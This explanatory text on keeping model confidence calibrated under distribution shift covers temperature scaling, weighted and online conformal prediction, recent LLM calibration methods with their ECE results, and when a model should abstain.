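If the errors aren't Gaussian, a network can learn a Student's t distribution instead, by outputting a prediction, a scale σ and the degrees of freedom ν for each case. Outliers then affect training less. An error of 10σ adds 50 to the Gaussian loss but only about 7 to the Student's t loss with ν = 3. The scale σ is smaller than the standard deviation, which is σ × √(ν / (ν − 2)), or 1.73σ for ν = 3. For ν of 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite and an ordinary pull is meaningless, so Bahl and colleagues test coverage instead.

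| Amplitude | Variables | Gaussian error bars | Effect of Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z boson and one gluon | 2 | Too large | No benefit |
| Z boson and two to four gluons | 5 to 11 | Slightly too small | No benefit |
| Higgs pair, simpler calculation | 2 | Too large | No benefit |
| Higgs pair, more precise calculation | 2 | Heavy tails, poor coverage | Almost perfect coverage |
| Top quarks and a Higgs boson, simpler calculation | 5 | About right | No benefit |
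| Top quarks and a Higgs boson, more precise calculation | 5 | Too large | Clear improvement |

Bahl and colleagues attribute the heavy tails of the pulls in the more precise Higgs-pair calculation to its small number of variables. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the simpler calculation has the same two variables and its pulls were roughly Gaussian, though too narrow. The simpler calculation also had more data, with 80,000 training examples compared with 6,320 examples in total for the more precise one. But when the researchers added the top quark's mass to the simpler calculation as a third variable, the pulls became clearly Gaussian and better calibrated, as their explanation predicts.

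For top quarks with a Higgs boson, a few difficult cases seem to have caused the heavy tails. The median relative error was about 0.007% in both calculations, but the mean was 0.055% in the simpler one and 0.21% in the more precise one. Most of the least accurate predictions were for collisions in which a top quark travelled almost parallel to the beam. In the more precise calculation, extra training data from the difficult regions improved coverage, and also using a Student's t distribution made it reliable.

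## Repairing a failed calibration and testing the repair

Once a tester has ruled out a fault in the analysis, the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy belongs to the model. The choice of repair depends mainly on which labels (known right answers) are available:

| Available data | Repair | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled new data | Refit the confidence | Later data resemble the new sample |
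| Labelled old data | Temperature scaling | Each level of confidence has the same accuracy as before |
| Labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs | Weighted conformal prediction | Only the mix of inputs has changed |
| A label after each prediction | Online adjustment | None, but only long-run coverage is guaranteed |

Refitting is the most reliable option and often needs few labels. In the shifted batch of 400 answers, the model stated 90% confidence and was right 78% of the time. Grading 100 such answers would measure the accuracy with a standard error of about 4 points. Replacing 90% with the measured accuracy would typically cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 12 points to 3. If the model uses many confidence levels, the tester has to fit a curve, which takes more data.

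### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects all the probabilities with a single number, T. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 2, probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% become 49%, 26%, 15% and 10%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The tester chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on graded answers.

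A single stated confidence p can be treated as a choice between two outcomes, right and wrong:

new confidence = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

For the 400 held-out answers, of which 88% were right, the best value is T = 1.10, which turns 90% into 88%. The shifted answers would need T = 1.74:

| Temperature | Confidence | Pull on held-out data | Pull on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 90% | 1.3 | 8.0 |
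| 1.10 | 88% | 0 | 6.2 |
| 1.74 | 78% | −4.8 | 0 |

The correction from held-out data removes only 2 of the 12 points of overconfidence on the shifted data. No single temperature works for both.

A temperature from the wrong data can even make calibration worse. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four open-weight models on multiple-choice exam questions. They fitted the temperature either on similar questions or on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses:

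| Model | Uncorrected ECE | T from exam questions | ECE | T from Alpaca | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

The Alpaca temperature was below 1 for Llama and Vicuna, so it raised both models' confidence on the exam questions, where they were already overconfident.

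Temperature scaling also can't fix every pattern of errors. The earlier Model A was underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 90%. A temperature above 1 lowers both, which makes the underconfidence at 60% worse. In the two-outcome version, no temperature can bring 87% below 50%, so temperature scaling could not have repaired the vision model that was right on only 22% of dark photographs.

### Multiplying the error bar

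For numerical predictions, the simplest repair is to multiply every error bar by the pull width. Physicists do something similar when they average measurements that disagree. If the scale factor √(χ² / (N − 1)) for N measurements is above 1, the Particle Data Group usually multiplies the error of the average by it.

The age model had a pull width of 1.90 ± 0.10 on scans of old prints. Multiplying its error bars by 1.9 brings the coverage of its 68% intervals on the scans to about 68%, if the errors are Gaussian. On ordinary photographs, where the error bars were already about right, the same factor raises that coverage to about 94%. The tester therefore needs separate factors for scans and photographs, and a way to tell the two kinds of image apart.

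The right repair for a bias is to shift the estimates, not to scale their error bars. In the earlier sensor example, the estimates for the new population were 1.5 too low, and the pulls had a mean of −2.1 and a width of 1. Adding 1.5 to each estimate restores the coverage of the 68% intervals from 13% to 68% without widening them. Multiplying the error bars by the pull width would change nothing, because the width is already 1. Multiplying them by the root-mean-square pull, 2.35, would raise coverage to only 59%.

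### Weighted conformal prediction

If the tester has inputs from the new data but no labels, the old errors can still be useful. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. For a 90% interval, the steps are:

1. Calculate the size of the model's error on each calibration case.
2. Give each case a weight w(x), the frequency of its input in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data.
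3. Calculate the weight of the new case in the same way, and treat its unknown error as infinite.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, including the new case's weight.
5. Starting from the smallest error, add up the weights until they reach 90%. The error at that point, q, gives an interval of the prediction ± q.

Suppose the calibration set has 80 photographs and 20 scans, but 80% of the new cases are scans. Each photograph gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and each scan a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For simplicity, assume every scan has a larger error than every photograph. Without weights, q is the 91st smallest error, which is the 11th smallest among the scans, so the interval contains the truth for about half of new scans and 62% of all new cases. With weights, q for a new scan is the 19th smallest of the 20 scan errors, and overall coverage is about 92%.

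If the weights are correct and the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed, weighted 90% intervals have average coverage of at least 90%. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. They created the shift by resampling the test cases, so they knew the true weights. On the shifted cases, ordinary 90% intervals had 82.2% coverage and weighted ones had 90.8%.

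Coverage varied more from split to split with weighting, because a few heavily weighted cases determined q. A common estimate of the effective number of calibration cases is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the photographs and scans this is 100² / 325, or about 31 instead of 100. With only 2 scans in the calibration set, each would have a weight of 40. A new scan would then hold 29% of the total weight, so the known errors could not reach 90% and the interval would be infinitely wide. That width is appropriate, since two scans provide very little information about the errors on scans.

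The largest weight alone can exaggerate the problem. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, a 2026 paper, gives an example with weights of about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everything else. Any bound that scales with the largest weight in effect shrinks the calibration set by a factor of 21. But those weights imply that the group grew from about 0.05% of cases to 1%. By the formula above, the effective number of cases falls by only about a sixth.

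In practice, the tester has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and use its odds that an input is new as that input's weight. This works poorly if the two sets hardly overlap, such as when the new inputs are in a language missing from the calibration data.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that weights can also correct for label shift, in which case they depend on how common each answer has become. In the earlier clinic example, the scan pattern appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 18% of scans at the second clinic show it, the share of sick patients there, s, can be found without new diagnoses by solving 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.18, which gives s = 10%. Bayes' rule then lowers the stated 90% to the correct 50%.

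### Online adjustment

Some labels arrive soon after the prediction, as with daily sales or tomorrow's weather. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use each outcome to adjust the next interval. If the target is 90% coverage, the method starts with a miss rate α of 10% and updates it after each prediction:

next α = α + γ × (0.1 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the interval missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the step size. At γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α from 10% to 9.55%, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises it to 10.05%. One miss therefore balances nine hits, which is the ratio expected at 90% coverage.

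Gibbs and Candès prove that after n predictions, the observed miss rate differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ) / (γn), however the data change. At γ = 0.005, this limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000. At γ = 0.05, the limit is 1.9 points after 1,000 predictions, but the intervals are much less stable. Three misses in a row would push α below zero, and the next interval would include every possible value. The guarantee can hold without assumptions about the data only because the method can give such useless intervals.

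The researchers tested the method on stock-market volatility, using a forecasting model refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. Coverage of the intervals with a fixed α was at times far from 90%, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adjustment, coverage over 500-day periods stayed within the range expected by chance. They chose the four stocks in the main comparison from 12 because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but the adjusted method also did well on the others.

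The best step size depends on how fast the data change, which is usually unknown. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later method that adapts to the size of the shift. Both methods need the outcome of each prediction. If a company learns outcomes only for answers that users complain about, the observed miss rate will be too high and the intervals will become too wide.

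### Four methods meant to hold under shift

Several groups have tried to keep a model's confidence calibrated on a new source without using any data from that source. Four methods from 2026 reduced ECE on unfamiliar data, but substantial errors often remained.

#### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The target for the first confidence is the share of 32 attempts at the question that succeed. The target for the second is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is rewarded for right answers, and also receives more reward the closer each confidence is to its target.

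They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems and compared CALIBER with several methods that ask for confidence only once. The table gives the ECE of the final confidence:

| Test questions | Number | 7B: before training / best rival / CALIBER | 30B: before training / best rival / CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no shift | 1,000 | 0.208 / 0.059 / 0.028 | 0.137 / 0.023 / 0.022 |
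| GPQA, graduate-level science | 198 | 0.419 / 0.127 / 0.093 | 0.248 / 0.090 / 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 0.276 / 0.121 / 0.082 | 0.298 / 0.119 / 0.111 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 4,326 | 0.720 / 0.464 / 0.296 | 0.887 / 0.374 / 0.399 |

The improvement over the untrained models is far larger than sampling error, but some of the differences from the best alternative are within it. On GPQA's 198 questions, accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so 0.093 and 0.127 are too close to rank, as are 0.111 and 0.119 on TriviaQA. The differences on SimpleQA are clear, and one of them favours the alternative. The 7B model was still overconfident on SimpleQA, with an average confidence of about 35% when it was right on 5% of questions.

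The choice of targets seems to matter. When the researchers swapped the two targets, ECE was higher on all three unfamiliar datasets for both models. But they report one selected version of each model, so the results don't show how much ECE varies between training runs.

#### Agreement between two answers

Zollo and colleagues calibrate without labels. For each calibration question, they sample two responses from the model and record whether the answers agree. They then fit a curve that converts a confidence score into the expected rate of agreement. The score can be the model's token probability or the output of a small predictor that takes the model's internal state as input. Once the curve is fitted, the model answers each new question only once.

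They tested shifts between groups of languages, between two maths datasets and among three question-answering datasets. These are average ECE values over six to nine models:

| Test data | Raw token probability | Corrected token probability | Learned score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same maths dataset | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Another maths dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Other languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
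| Same question-answering dataset | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| Another question-answering dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

The corrected token probability was the best choice without a shift, but it was worse than no correction on another maths dataset. The learned score had the lowest ECE under every shift. Its advantage over the raw probability on maths was only 0.006, too small to trust with 1,000 questions per dataset. The method's mathematical guarantee covers agreement but not accuracy, and Zollo and colleagues note that it no longer applies after a shift.

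#### Training for less concentrated probabilities

Jin and colleagues' method, CALM, is a "bilevel" procedure. One level trains the model to give correct answers. The other adjusts the scale and offset of each token's score to spread out the model's probabilities on separate inputs, which need no labels.

After the models were trained on Alpaca, their ECE on the exam questions fell from 0.178 to 0.105 for Llama, from 0.058 to 0.038 for Vicuna, from 0.112 to 0.088 for OLMo and from 0.335 to 0.082 for Mistral. Mistral's accuracy also fell, from 60% to 52%. For OLMo, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than training did, at 0.061.

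The results for two models depended heavily on the random seed. Over three training runs, average ECE (± standard deviation) was 0.110 ± 0.085 for Llama and 0.149 ± 0.121 for Mistral, so Llama's improvement could be chance. The other two models varied by only 0.002.

A second test used one set of factual questions for training and 300 questions from another for evaluation. Mean ECE was 0.067 after training, compared with 0.085 for the original models. With 300 questions and ten evenly filled bins, noise alone would give a calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.06, so this test can't reliably rank the methods.

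#### Keeping an early copy of the model

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed that calibration is often best early in training and then worsens while accuracy improves only slightly. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves an early copy of the model and penalises the final model when its predictions move too far from the copy's. A second penalty uses the copy's internal features to keep confidence lower for cases that lie between classes.

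They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on easy science questions and tested it on three other sets, with three training runs for each method:

| Test questions | Number | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, best rival | ECE, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder science | 1,172 | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.093 |
| Other science | 1,000 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Common sense | 1,221 | 0.254 | 0.161 | 0.125 |

EUA-Cal's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is well supported. Its lead over the best rival is fairly convincing only on common-sense questions, since accuracy on the harder science questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. EUA-Cal also had lower ECE than most rivals on small images corrupted by blur, noise and other effects, at every strength of corruption.

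The four studies started from different models and measured different forms of confidence, so their results don't show which method is best. They tested new subjects, languages and image quality, but none tested questions whose right answers had changed since training.

### Fresh data for the final test

The tester has to check a repair on answers not used to fit it. The pull of a successful repair on 400 fresh answers has a width of √(1 + 400/400) ≈ 1.4 instead of 1, because the fitted confidence of 88%, which also came from 400 answers, has a sampling error too. A pull of 2.5 after the repair would therefore be only about 1.8 standard deviations from zero.

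Trying many repairs on one shifted set causes a similar problem, because the set gradually becomes another tuning set. Suppose 12 repairs all leave a true gap of 5 points, and each measurement has an independent error of 2 points. On average, the best of the 12 will appear to leave a gap of only about 1.7 points. The effect is smaller when the errors are related, as they are when every repair is tested on the same questions, but it grows with each new attempt.

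Published results can have this problem. Jin and colleagues tried 12 combinations of training settings for each model under shift and chose the one with the lowest ECE among those that kept enough accuracy. The ECE values they list for the chosen settings are identical to their main results, which suggests that they used the same questions to choose the settings and to report the results. Finlay and colleagues chose each model version on the same maths questions they used for the unshifted result, but made no further choices on the other three datasets.

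A tester can avoid this by setting aside one shifted set until the end. It should differ from the sets used for tuning, for example by containing languages not used to choose the repair.

### Why unlabelled data can't certify calibration

The clinic example also shows why assumptions are unavoidable. Suppose 180 of 1,000 scans at the second clinic show the pattern, and the classifier uses nothing else. Two explanations fit equally well:

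| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with the pattern | 180 | 180 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 244 |
| Probability of disease given the pattern | 50% | 90% |

The classifier's stated 90% is far too high under label shift but exactly right under covariate shift. The scans are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the scans and the classifier's outputs can distinguish them. More unlabelled scans wouldn't help, but diagnosing 20 of the patients with the pattern usually would, since we would expect about 10 of them to be sick under label shift and about 18 under covariate shift.

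Some methods assume a maximum size for the shift instead of a particular kind. Gibbs and Candès describe earlier work by Cauchois and colleagues that widens the intervals to guarantee coverage for every shift up to a chosen size. But no one can check whether the chosen size is large enough without labels from the new data. With no limit on the shift, the intervals would have to include every possible answer to guarantee coverage.

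### When to abstain

If no repair is reliable, it may be better for the model to abstain or pass the question to a person, depending on how harmful mistakes are. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 80%. The 400 held-out answers score 352 − 4 × 48 = +160, while the shifted ones score 312 − 4 × 88 = −40. After temperature scaling on held-out data, the model's stated confidence on the shifted questions is still 88%, so it would answer them all and lose 40 points.

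Abstaining on only some questions requires a way to find the risky ones. Zollo and colleagues ranked answers by confidence and removed the lowest-ranked ones, varying the share removed from 5% to 90%. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose more when they ranked by their learned score than by token probabilities or written confidence. But the calibration and test questions came from the same datasets, so the result doesn't show that the ranking still works after a shift.

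When confidence is the same for every answer, as in the shifted batch, it can't help choose which questions to answer, but the type of question might. If the batch has 60 factual questions and 340 arithmetic problems, as in the earlier example, answering only the factual ones gives 57 right and 3 wrong, a score of +45. For the vision model that failed in severe low light, the simplest safeguard would be to measure the brightness of each photograph and ask for a new one if it is too dark.
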